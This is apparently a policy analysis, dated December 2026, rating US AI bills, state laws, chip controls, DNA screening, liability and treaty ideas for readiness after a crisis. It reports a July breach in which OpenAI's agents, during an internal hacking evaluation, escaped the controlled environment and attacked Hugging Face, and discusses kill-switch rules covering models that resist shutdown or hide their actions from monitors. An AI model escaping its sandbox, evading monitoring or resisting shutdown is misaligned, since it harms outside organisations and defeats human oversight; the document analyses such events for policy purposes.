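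The draft would also give new powers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. CAISI could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Limiting how fast capabilities grow would require measuring that growth, and there is no agreed unit for it.

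The commerce secretary would be able to issue emergency orders almost as soon as the act became law, but most other provisions would take effect 18 months later. If the president signed it in March 2027, most of the duties would begin in September 2028. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem.

The MONITOR Act, by Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would test the models, as in the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues write that this licensing system would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. But the June order only invited companies to submit their models, so compulsory approval would be a large change in law even if companies have been cooperating.

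Licensing differs from a power to block mainly in what happens when the regulator is slow. Under licensing, a model stays off the market until the regulator approves it, so a staff shortage delays safe models as well as dangerous ones. If the regulator must object to stop a release, the same shortage lets dangerous models through. Anyone who thinks a single bad release could be catastrophic will prefer licensing, while people who worry more about falling behind China, or about officials favouring one company, will prefer that the government has to justify blocking a release.

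Neither proposal has much of a legislative record. Beyer said in November that the sponsors were still consulting experts and safety leaders on the text, in coordination with the relevant committees. He co-chairs the new AI safety caucus, which gives him an audience, but he can't set a committee's calendar. Schiff will be in the Senate majority from January. A bill creating a regulator in the Commerce Department would probably go to the Commerce Committee under Maria Cantwell, who already favours audits.

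Federal testing had been proposed before 2026. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) reproduces a bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, that would have set up a secure testing programme to supply Congress with data for later regulation. The 2026 proposals advance on that bill mainly by spelling out more of the regulation itself.

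### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. It would permanently ban companies from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. When WLRN surveyed the bills on 16 September, the two had published a summary but had not introduced the bill.

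The summary defines artificial superintelligence as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate humans, for instance by overthrowing the US government. The first part needs a list of abilities and a standard of comparison, since ordinary software already beats people at arithmetic and chess and nobody wants to ban it. The second part describes the danger better but is harder to test, because an experiment that confirmed the ability would cause the harm the definition describes.

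A ban on development is also difficult because someone has to decide, while a company is still training a model, that the ban will cover the finished product. No federal agency has that job or an accepted way to do it.

The ban does worst of the five proposals on the readiness test. Its lack of text is a smaller handicap than it seems, because Congress passed short measures in 2001 that nobody had drafted beforehand. Lawyers could write a one-sentence prohibition overnight, but they would need much longer to define what it covers in terms a court could apply to a particular model.

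### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsor the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which was introduced in the House on 23 July. The bill runs to fifteen widely spaced pages and would add a section to the Homeland Security Act.

The U.S. House text covers AI systems developed using computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system, makes it available to others through an online service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

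Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Homeland Security would have to issue rules requiring these companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users or shut the system down. The bill would not require anyone to test models for danger. Companies would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Four things count:

- interference by the system with a lawful instruction to shut it down
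- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The secretary of homeland security can order the company to act, up to a complete shutdown, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determining that a covered incident has occurred. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but must obey in the meantime. It can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington. Defying an order costs up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations.

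The bill would leave state AI laws in place, except that nobody could use state open-records laws to obtain information that companies give the department in confidence. Lieu told Bloomberg Government that he would reject any bill that treated federal standards as a ceiling, according to Broadband Breakfast.

A shutdown power works only on copies of a model that the developer controls. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with enough hardware can run a copy that the developer cannot switch off. The secretary would have to consider how companies release their weights when deciding which systems to cover, but no order could recall weights that people have already downloaded.

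Anthropic has given members of Congress its own draft bill, which would make halting a model much harder. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the model, and no other agency could suspend it. The department could ask only if there was a foreseeable danger that the model would soon do over $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

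Anthropic has an interest in limiting the government's power over its products, but a judge would be some protection against an administration that wanted to punish a company it disliked. Under Lieu's bill, the company goes to court after the secretary acts. This relies more on the secretary's judgment but is faster, and a few hours could make a large difference if AI agents were shutting down payment systems.

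### Would the Kill Switch Act have covered the July breach?

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach of Hugging Face, and Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) presented it as a response. But the text on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of 13 July, the last day of the attack and three days before Hugging Face made it public, so Lieu's office had almost certainly begun the bill for other reasons. The sponsors then attached it to the breach, a clear case of coupling.

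This timing may explain why the bill fits the breach poorly. OpenAI said the attack took place during an internal evaluation that prompts models to attempt "advanced exploitation", or breaking into computer systems. Broadband Breakfast notes that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". It adds that the bill concerns systems offered to third parties, whereas the test used an unreleased OpenAI model.

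The model's unreleased status is the weaker obstacle. The definition of a covered company requires it to offer a system to others, but the definition of a covered system depends only on the cost of its computing power. OpenAI sells access to other expensive models, so a court could hold that the company is covered and that its unreleased models are covered too. Nextgov also reports that the attack involved several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

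A company could argue that the conditions apply to each model separately, but the bill would then also miss nearly every new model, because a model released in July has no revenue from the previous calendar year. Congress would hardly want a law on the most powerful AI systems to exempt each one until its second year. The department could settle the question when it updates both definitions by rule, as the bill requires.

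The testing exclusion is harder to get around. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment that simulates real-world conditions and uses adversarial methods to find flaws. The attack on Hugging Face fell outside that definition because the agents had broken out of the controlled environment and reached a real company's servers. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The agents were still working on OpenAI's evaluation, so OpenAI's lawyers would have a good argument that the attack happened within such testing.

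The government could answer that the test included only what OpenAI had set up, and that an attack on an outside company could not be part of it. A court might accept this, but the wording favours OpenAI.

If the court did accept it, the breach would probably qualify as a loss of control, because OpenAI had not meant its agents to attack Hugging Face. That ground needs no minimum harm, which matters because the breach killed nobody and $100 million of damage could be difficult to prove. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, so its report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after it told the public. The secretary can order a shutdown only after an incident has occurred, and the attack had ended a week before OpenAI traced it, so an order could only have prevented a repeat.

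So the bill probably would not have covered the breach, and would have changed little if it had. The department could not fix this by rule, because it can update the definitions of companies and systems but not of incidents. Congress could fix it by adding a sentence saying that the testing exclusion does not apply when a system enters computers whose owners have not agreed to the test. *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) describes a model breaking out of a sealed cybersecurity test, so Lieu knows where the attack began. He could add the sentence when he reintroduces the bill.

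### What the state laws supply

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 has been in force the longest, since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

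Several of these numbers reappear in federal drafts. The Kill Switch Act has the same revenue threshold and 15-day deadline. Anthropic's draft uses the figures that define a catastrophic risk in SB 53, 50 people and $1 billion, and Baker Botts notes that the draft borrows language from California's laws. Drafters seem to be settling on common terms, though the matching numbers do not prove that Lieu's office copied from California.

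Copying the state text would also copy its gaps. SB 53, as the legislature passed it in 2025, treats loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the July breach would not count on that ground. The bill also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, except during an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. Lieu could borrow the wording of this exclusion, which is narrower than the Kill Switch Act's because deception during an evaluation designed to test hacking would still count.

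New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the changes Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated before signing it removed that prohibition. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts that the Illinois legislature passed SB 315 shortly before the federal draft of June 2026. The two laws show that the main ideas can win votes in more than one state, but they are too new to show how well the rules work.

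California's SB 813 is the most relevant state bill on outside audits. As Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, it would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have received some protection from lawsuits. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts also rely on government-approved private bodies. No state had run such a system for even a year by December 2026, so drafters can reuse wording from SB 813 but have little experience to learn from.

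The kill switch also has a precedent in California, where the legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down the copies of a model that they controlled, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The idea therefore has a longer legislative record than Lieu's bill, although a veto in a Democratic state does not help the case for it.

Congress can therefore find usable text in state law on safety plans, public reports and incident reporting. It will find much less on licensing a model before release or ordering a company to stop, since SB 53 and the final RAISE Act do neither. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have displaced the state rules just as officials were beginning to learn from them.

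### Auditors, standards and CAISI

The REAL ID Act showed how long a law can take to work if nobody has prepared the means to carry it out. The main AI bills depend on a capable testing centre, independent auditors and agreed methods for both to use, all of which are in short supply.

CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute under President Joe Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Congress has never formally authorised it, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes, so a commerce secretary could reorganise it again without Congress's approval. The June draft would have given it a basis in law and authorised $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, though Congress would still have had to provide the money in a separate bill. The centre would have written voluntary guidelines and evaluated models,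 which is much less than the SAFE AI Act would require of it.

Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that CAISI's access to models currently depends on voluntary agreements with developers, and that its work largely concerns national security risks. Hatheway also reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector, where the pay is far better, and that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. A government tester therefore has to compete with companies for staff and use their computing power.

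The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, which should at least ease the second problem, because they could test a model where it already runs. But evaluators who spend years in a company's offices may come to share the views of its staff, or hope for a job there. Rotating them between companies would help, if CAISI had enough staff to do so.

Private auditors are not obviously more independent. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) observes that safety claims about AI systems still rest entirely on tests run by the companies or by vendors they choose. It proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators, so that an auditor's income would not depend on pleasing the company it audits. The White House accord will give auditors some practice, but it has the same weakness.

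The third gap is in methods. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, which includes tests for severe risks, comparable public reports and outside audits. It found that these requirements are "a sequence with unstated prerequisites" because they depend on methods that do not yet exist. The criticism applies at least as strongly to bills that would let officials block a model based on a test. If two auditors can reach different results on the same model because they used different methods, a company will have good grounds to challenge the decision in court.

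A similar measurement problem held up the FAA's rule on airport screening companies for years, so the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay seems less timid. The delay may even be too short, because it is much easier to score whether a screener spots a fake gun in an X-ray image than to score a model's willingness to deceive its developer.

The case against waiting is also reasonable, because a model that appears safe under a crude test may be safer than one nobody has tested, and methods tend to improve once people have to use them. SB 53's duties to publish plans and report incidents need no accredited auditors, so Congress could start similar duties soon after enactment and phase in compulsory testing later.

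The Kill Switch Act relies on a different agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security. Congress gave that agency up to three and a half years to write the rules for reporting cyber incidents. Lieu's bill would give it 90 days to write rules on shutting down AI systems, which it has less experience with. The bill also allows 180 days for voluntary technical standards on shutdown, so the compulsory rules would be due three months before the standards.

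The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced in September, is aimed directly at the shortage of standards. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop ways to discover, monitor and control AI agents. The bill would not give anyone the power to halt a model, but organisations could use the resulting guidelines to catch the kind of behaviour that led to the July breach.

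### Which proposals are closest to ready

The table applies the readiness test as of 4 December 2026. The last column is based on a scenario in which a model already in public use has caused a visible disaster, such as the imagined failure of card payments.

| Proposal | Text | Legislative record | Capacity | Placed sponsor | Fit with the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Complete bill | Introduced and referred to two committees | Needs a new office and licensed auditors | Obernolte, in the minority from January | Good |
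| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Section-by-section summary | None as a new bill | The same, plus audits of self-improvement | Trahan, in the majority from January | Good |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | None | Needs many government evaluators | Beyer, co-chair of the AI safety caucus | Good for emergency orders, slow for testing |
| MONITOR Act | New bill | No committee action | Needs a licensing office and auditors | Schiff, in the majority from January | Good, if tests would have caught the danger |
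| AI Kill Switch Act | Complete bill | Introduced, in the Homeland Security Committee | Existing agency, but only 90 days for the rules | Lieu, in the House Democratic leadership from January | Good, unless the disaster began in a test |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Summary only in September | None | No agency or accepted test | None in a controlling post | Weak, unless the model met the definition |

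Of the sponsors of these bills, Lieu is the best placed to get a vote, on his AI Kill Switch Act. House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, on 18 November, so he will help to set the House agenda. He does not, however, run the Homeland Security Committee, where the bill sits. He told Bloomberg Government on 9 November that Congress could pass the bill in the weeks before the new Congress begins. That looks unlikely without a crisis, because no committee has voted on it and only four weeks remain.

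After a crisis, Congress would probably find an emergency shutdown power the easiest part to enact. The FRONTIER, SAFE, MONITOR and Kill Switch Acts all include some power to halt or block a model. Such a power is simple to explain, and officials can use it before an auditing industry exists. But Congress could write one quickly without any of these bills, as it wrote the authorisation to use military force in 2001. The existing texts would help mainly with details that are easy to get wrong in a hurry, such as whether the power covers an accident during a test.

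An earlier draft should help more with complicated rules such as audits and licensing. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic representative from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that disclosure, transparency and outside audits already appeal to both the large developers and the safety advocates. But an auditing law passed within weeks of a disaster would have to either delay its main duties, as the SAFE AI Act does, or give the Commerce Department broad authority to work out the methods later. Congress gave a new agency that kind of authority over airport screening, but the agency could at least see what a screener's job was. A new AI regulator would have to work out what a competent audit is while companies continued to release models.

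## Chip controls, liability, gene-synthesis screening and international agreements

The AI proposals closest to enactment on 4 December 2026 would restrict China's access to AI chips and the machines that make them, rather than regulate AI models. Congressional leaders have agreed to put these proposals in the annual defence bill. Other indirect proposals would make companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, let victims sue when AI agents hack them, and protect employees who report dangers. Some researchers want governments to draft an international agreement now, so that it is ready to sign after a disaster.

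### Three bills on chips

Companies train and run frontier models on specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. The Commerce Department decides which chips may go to China and can change its rules without asking Congress. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act that month. The bill would have required that Congress be told of chip sales to adversaries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). Mast took the procedure from Congress's long-standing review of major arms sales.

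The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes two other bills. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track advanced chips abroad, because some buyers divert legal shipments to China. The Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from selling advanced chipmaking equipment to China.

The AI OVERWATCH Act already did well on the readiness test by the summer of 2026. Mast's House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 21 January, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology* (2026). The Foreign Affairs Committee lists the chairman of the Intelligence Committee as an original cosponsor. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced a Senate version on 30 April. AIP's *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified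 Exports and Restrictions on Weaponizable Advanced Technology* (2026) lists two Republican and three Democratic cosponsors for it.

The sponsors could also move their text from one bill to another. In June Mast offered it as an amendment to the House defence bill. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would have inserted it at the same place in the 2018 export control law as the US Congress' original *AI OVERWATCH Act*. Banks had got it into the Senate defence bill by 15 July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). By November the Senate version contained all three chip bills.

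On 14 July the Senate fell short of the 60 votes needed to begin debate on the defence bill, partly because Democrats objected to Trump's military actions involving Iran. The House passed its version eight days later on a largely party-line vote. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* notes that the House text would also create a programme for reporting AI incidents, but only inside the Defense Department.

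Capacity was the weakest point. The Commerce Department already licenses chip exports, but the semiconductor industry's trade association called chip-security mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That objection became somewhat weaker on 30 November, when Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use Nvidia's location-tracking software.

### What the scandal added

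A proposal attached to a must-pass bill can still be removed. In October 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, by Banks and the Massachusetts Democrat Elizabeth Warren, which would have given American companies priority in buying AI chips. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) reports that negotiators then took it out of that year's defence bill because the White House opposed it. Nvidia had led the lobbying against it. The defence bill did include new limits on American investment in Chinese technology, described in Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026). Those limits extended rules the Treasury already enforced, which probably made them easier for the administration to accept.

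A scandal helped the chip bills of 2026. On 29 October *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, to be a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. China's foreign ministry calls the allegations unfounded. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer and already faced claims that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues recount that Huang admitted an affair on 8 November, resigned four days later, and returned 11 days after that because Trump had lobbied Nvidia's board.

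The bills' sponsors responded quickly to the scandal. Banks and Warren cited it in a joint statement on 9 November. Ten days later Mast released licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by May.

The Chip Security Act was a reasonable fit for the allegations against Megaspeed because they concerned diverted chips, though Huang's private life has no bearing on whether a chip tracker works. The Match Act deals mainly with Dutch and Japanese toolmakers, but its sponsor, Senator Pete Ricketts, also cited Megaspeed when he called for its passage, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

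On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the three bills needed to enter the final defence package. He then opened a televised hearing at which senators questioned Huang. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the bills had changed little in the negotiations. One concession lets foreign toolmakers keep servicing restricted machines in China with American permission.

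The bills had now got past the stage at which the GAIN AI Act failed. The scandal probably helped by making Nvidia's lobbying less welcome, but it might have led only to hearings without other changes since 2025. Democrats had won the elections, and Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, supported the bills. The White House had added its own provisions on Chinese use of overseas data centres, and Trump had said repeatedly that China should not get Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are a generation ahead of the H200.

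Both chambers still have to pass the package, and Trump has to sign it. Darrell West of Brookings argues in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would sign it with almost anything attached, because he wants the defence money and funding for the Iran war. Congress had not released the final text by 3 December, and accounts of it differ. Eastland writes that the AI OVERWATCH Act would block Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban in an updated draft.

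Congress also used the defence bill to tighten export controls in 1998, when it put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles after reports that American satellite companies might have helped China improve its rockets. A former congressman who voted for that measure argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and that chip buyers could do the same. He points out that the Chinese company Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Fast-growing demand could explain part of that rise, and the Match Act is meant to make such chips harder to produce. But the satellite example is a fair warning about responding to a scandal with a rule that will outlast it.

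### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A biologist who needs a piece of DNA can order it by sending the sequence to a company. A company that screens orders first compares the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and checks who the customer is. Some laboratories make DNA on their own benchtop machines, so the manufacturers have to build the check into the machine. A terrorist might learn from an AI model how to make a virus, but he would still need the DNA.

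Many large gene-synthesis suppliers already screen orders voluntarily. In 2024 the Biden White House issued a framework under which federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Anna Eshoo had introduced a bill in 2023 to make screening compulsory regardless of who paid for the order, but it did not become law.

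California's AB 1864 would require DNA suppliers and makers of benchtop synthesis machines to follow federal screening standards. The legislature had already passed the bill and it was on its way to Governor Newsom when Lehane endorsed it for OpenAI on 9 September. Congress can use the text of such a bill and cite the legislature's votes whether or not the governor signs it.

AB 1864 refers to federal standards, which keeps the bill short and spares suppliers a separate set of Californian rules. But the bill is only as strong as those standards, and California's requirement would weaken if federal officials weakened their list of dangerous sequences.

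On the readiness test, screening does well on text and fairly well on capacity, because the industry already knows how to do it. Its weakness in Washington is sponsorship, because California's legislators cannot bring AB 1864 before Congress. Screening would closely fit a biological attack if the attacker had ordered DNA from a supplier that did not screen orders, but not if he had stolen a natural pathogen from a laboratory.

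### Lawsuits and whistleblowers

Hugging Face would have found it hard to sue OpenAI under existing computer crime law. The main federal statute lets a hacking victim sue, but it generally requires intentional access, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack anyone. Hugging Face could have claimed negligence instead, but it would have had to persuade a court that OpenAI owed it a duty and failed to take reasonable care.

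Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act and Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would give victims a clearer right to sue. The law firm Crowell & Moring says the bills would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents. The July breach, in which OpenAI was both developer and operator, is the kind of case the bills are meant to cover.

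Liability needs no new regulator, because existing courts can enforce it. It also gives companies a reason to prevent harms that no rule-writer has foreseen. But compensation cannot undo a catastrophe, and a company may not have enough money to pay for the damage. Liability is also a weak deterrent when several companies' models are involved and nobody can show which one caused the harm.

In 2001, Congress gave the airlines financial aid and, in the same law, capped how much they could owe in lawsuits over the September 11 attacks. If a crisis threatened to bankrupt a major AI company, Congress could limit its liability in the same way, especially if hospitals and banks depended on its models.

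Whistleblower protections are easier to prepare because Congress can copy those that cover other industries. The Labor Department already handles complaints from airline and finance workers who say their employers punished them for reporting violations. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act along similar lines, and Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced a House version. California's SB 53 already protects some employees of frontier developers. Crowell & Moring notes that Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws and has just won a seat in the House, also wants federal AI whistleblower protections.

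This would fit a crisis best if investigators found that employees had known of the danger and kept quiet. It would be much less relevant to an accident that surprised everyone inside the company. The idea that insiders know more than the government is easy to explain, because the public learned about Anthropic's visa applications months after they happened.

### Three crises and their international results

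In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that binding international rules on frontier AI are currently close to impossible. The United States has little reason to restrain its own industry by treaty, and China cannot accept inspections that open its models' weights to outsiders. Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis could change this, and they look at three earlier crises to see when it might.

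The 2007–08 financial crisis led to the largest international reforms. Banks were failing in all the major economies at once, officials understood how the panic spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the authority to act. Governments made the G20 their main economic forum, turned an earlier body into the Financial Stability Board, and agreed on the Basel III rules for bank capital. Poorer countries had little influence over these rules, even though the crisis had hurt them too.

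In May 2017, WannaCry, a program that locked computer files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. A researcher stopped the spread on the first evening by buying an internet domain name. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, but few international rules followed, because no international body was responsible for making them. The paper also says the attack clarified norms against hacking hospitals, though United Nations experts had developed such norms by 2015.

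Covid-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts but led to few lasting international arrangements. The World Health Organization could not enforce its advice, and governments competed for vaccines and quarrelled over where the virus came from.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules if the problem is undeniable, all major powers suffer alike, experts in the field already have authority, and a coordinating body exists. Three cases can illustrate these conditions but not test them. They also draw different lessons for different kinds of crisis, expecting the broadest agreements from those that hit all the major powers but quicker coordination from narrow technical ones. WannaCry was narrow and Covid-19 hit everybody, but neither led to much international agreement or coordination.

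### When a warning shot leads to a treaty

Writers on AI policy often hope for a "warning shot", an event that makes a larger danger obvious without being the full catastrophe. Only some past warning shots have led to treaties.

The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania alarmed governments around the world but produced no treaty. The damage stayed within the United States, and American regulators could correct the failures themselves. The American nuclear industry set up an institute to inspect its members' plants, and after the Chernobyl disaster, operators worldwide copied it. The response to one warning shot can therefore serve as a model for the response to a later one.

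Chernobyl's reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later, before Moscow had admitted the accident. This exposed a specific gap in international law, which did not oblige a government to warn its neighbours. The International Atomic Energy Agency had nuclear experts, treaty lawyers and the Soviet Union as a member, and within five months governments adopted two conventions, one on early notification and one on assistance. The Fukushima accident in 2011 received the same maximum severity rating, but the obvious gap had already been filled, and governments agreed only to a non-binding plan. Having an institution in place was therefore not enough to produce new binding rules.

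The ozone treaty also took years to prepare. Scientists warned in 1974 that certain industrial chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, and the chemical industry resisted regulation for a decade. By the time researchers reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, the United Nations Environment Programme already had a forum for negotiations. The chemical company DuPont went from opposing regulation to supporting it because it had substitutes it could sell, and the Reagan administration backed a strong treaty. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987.

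The SARS outbreak of 2003 led to stronger international reporting rules in 2005. Covid-19 led to a pandemic agreement in 2025, after more than three years of talks, but the United States is not part of it and no one has the power to enforce it.

The quick successes shared five conditions: a capable institution, a clear cause, harm across borders, governments with compatible interests, and a workable solution. These conditions overlap, and anyone who picks famous cases in hindsight can find conditions that fit them. Still, they suggest why an AI treaty would be difficult. A large AI accident would probably cross borders, and its cause can be clear, as when OpenAI quickly identified its own agents. But AI has no counterpart to the atomic energy agency, and the United States and China see each other as the main danger.

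### A treaty in the drawer

Wilkinson and colleagues mainly recommend drafting "off-the-shelf" agreements before a crisis. Their example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits a group of greenhouse gases used in refrigeration. A full draft existed years before governments were willing to accept it. An AI agreement would need a fixed core of obligations, separate modules that negotiators could match to the crisis, and existing bodies to enforce it. Governments would agree in advance on "red lines", such as help with biological weapons, that would trigger emergency procedures.

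Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that drafters leave questions of enforcement, cost-sharing and sovereignty until governments decide whether to bring the agreement into force. Governments would fight hardest over these questions, so an agreement that leaves them open is not shelf-ready in the sense used for laws, though it could still save time on definitions and procedures. A duty to notify other governments when a model escapes its developer's control would be the easiest part to prepare, since it is short and has a precedent in the notification convention adopted after Chernobyl.

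The paper's other recommendations would be useful even without a treaty. Government AI safety institutes would get a formal emergency role and the money for it. Governments would define in law which events give them temporary powers, and courts would review how those powers were used. AI companies would build shutdown mechanisms into their systems and set up emergency channels to officials. Allied countries would form joint teams of technical experts and rehearse crises together.

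A formal treaty would also need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, the same share needed to override a veto. A president can make some agreements without the Senate, but the next president can easily abandon most of them.

### Three possible crises

The table rates the proposals in this section and the previous one for three crises. In the first, someone uses an AI model to help make and release a pathogen. In the second, criminals use a commercial model to disable hospitals across several states. In the third, a company's AI agents escape its control and damage other organisations. Only the rating for fit differs between crises, so the table gives the other four ratings once.

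The ratings are judgements as of 4 December 2026, and a reasonable person could move many of them by one step. Text is good if it is a complete bill or draft, and fair if it is a summary or leaves a central choice open. Record is good if the proposal has had a favourable vote in Congress, and fair if a state legislature has passed something similar. Capacity is good if an existing body could start soon, fair if it would need new methods, and poor if the proposal needs a new office or profession. Sponsor is good if the sponsor will hold a leadership post from January or has the support of someone who will, and fair if the sponsor will be in the majority but has neither.

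| Proposal | Text | Record | Capacity | Sponsor | Fit: biological attack | Fit: cyberattack | Fit: escaped agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Good | Good | Fair | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Gene-synthesis screening, as in AB 1864 | Good | Fair | Fair | Poor | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Liability for AI agents | Fair | Poor | Good | Fair | Poor | Fair | Good |
| Whistleblower protection | Good | Fair | Good | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair |
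| International agreement | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Good | Fair | Poor | Poor | Good | Good | Good |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Fair | Fair | Poor | Fair | Good | Good | Good |
| SAFE AI Act (House draft) | Good | Poor | Poor | Fair | Good | Good | Good |
| MONITOR Act | Good | Poor | Poor | Fair | Good | Good | Fair |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Good | Fair | Fair | Good | Poor | Fair | Good |
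| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Fair | Poor | Poor | Fair | Poor | Fair | Good |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Good | Poor | Fair | Poor | Good | Good | Good |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Fair | Poor | Good | Fair | Poor | Fair | Good |

Crowell & Moring report that Sanders and Casar introduced the superintelligence ban in both chambers in September, and that its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to enter secured systems without authorisation and to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. The bill's text rates only fair because this definition would be hard to apply to a model still in training. An escaped agent might meet it, but a model that only gives advice about viruses would not.

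The Kill Switch Act is poorly suited to stopping a biological attack because the model would have finished helping long before anyone fell ill. It might interrupt a cyberattack in progress, but its list of incidents mainly covers unintended behaviour rather than deliberate criminal use. The MONITOR Act would offer only moderate protection against escaped agents because it requires approval before release, and the July attack involved an unreleased model.

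The FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and Anthropic's draft fit all three crises. These ratings assume that the developer still controls the model.

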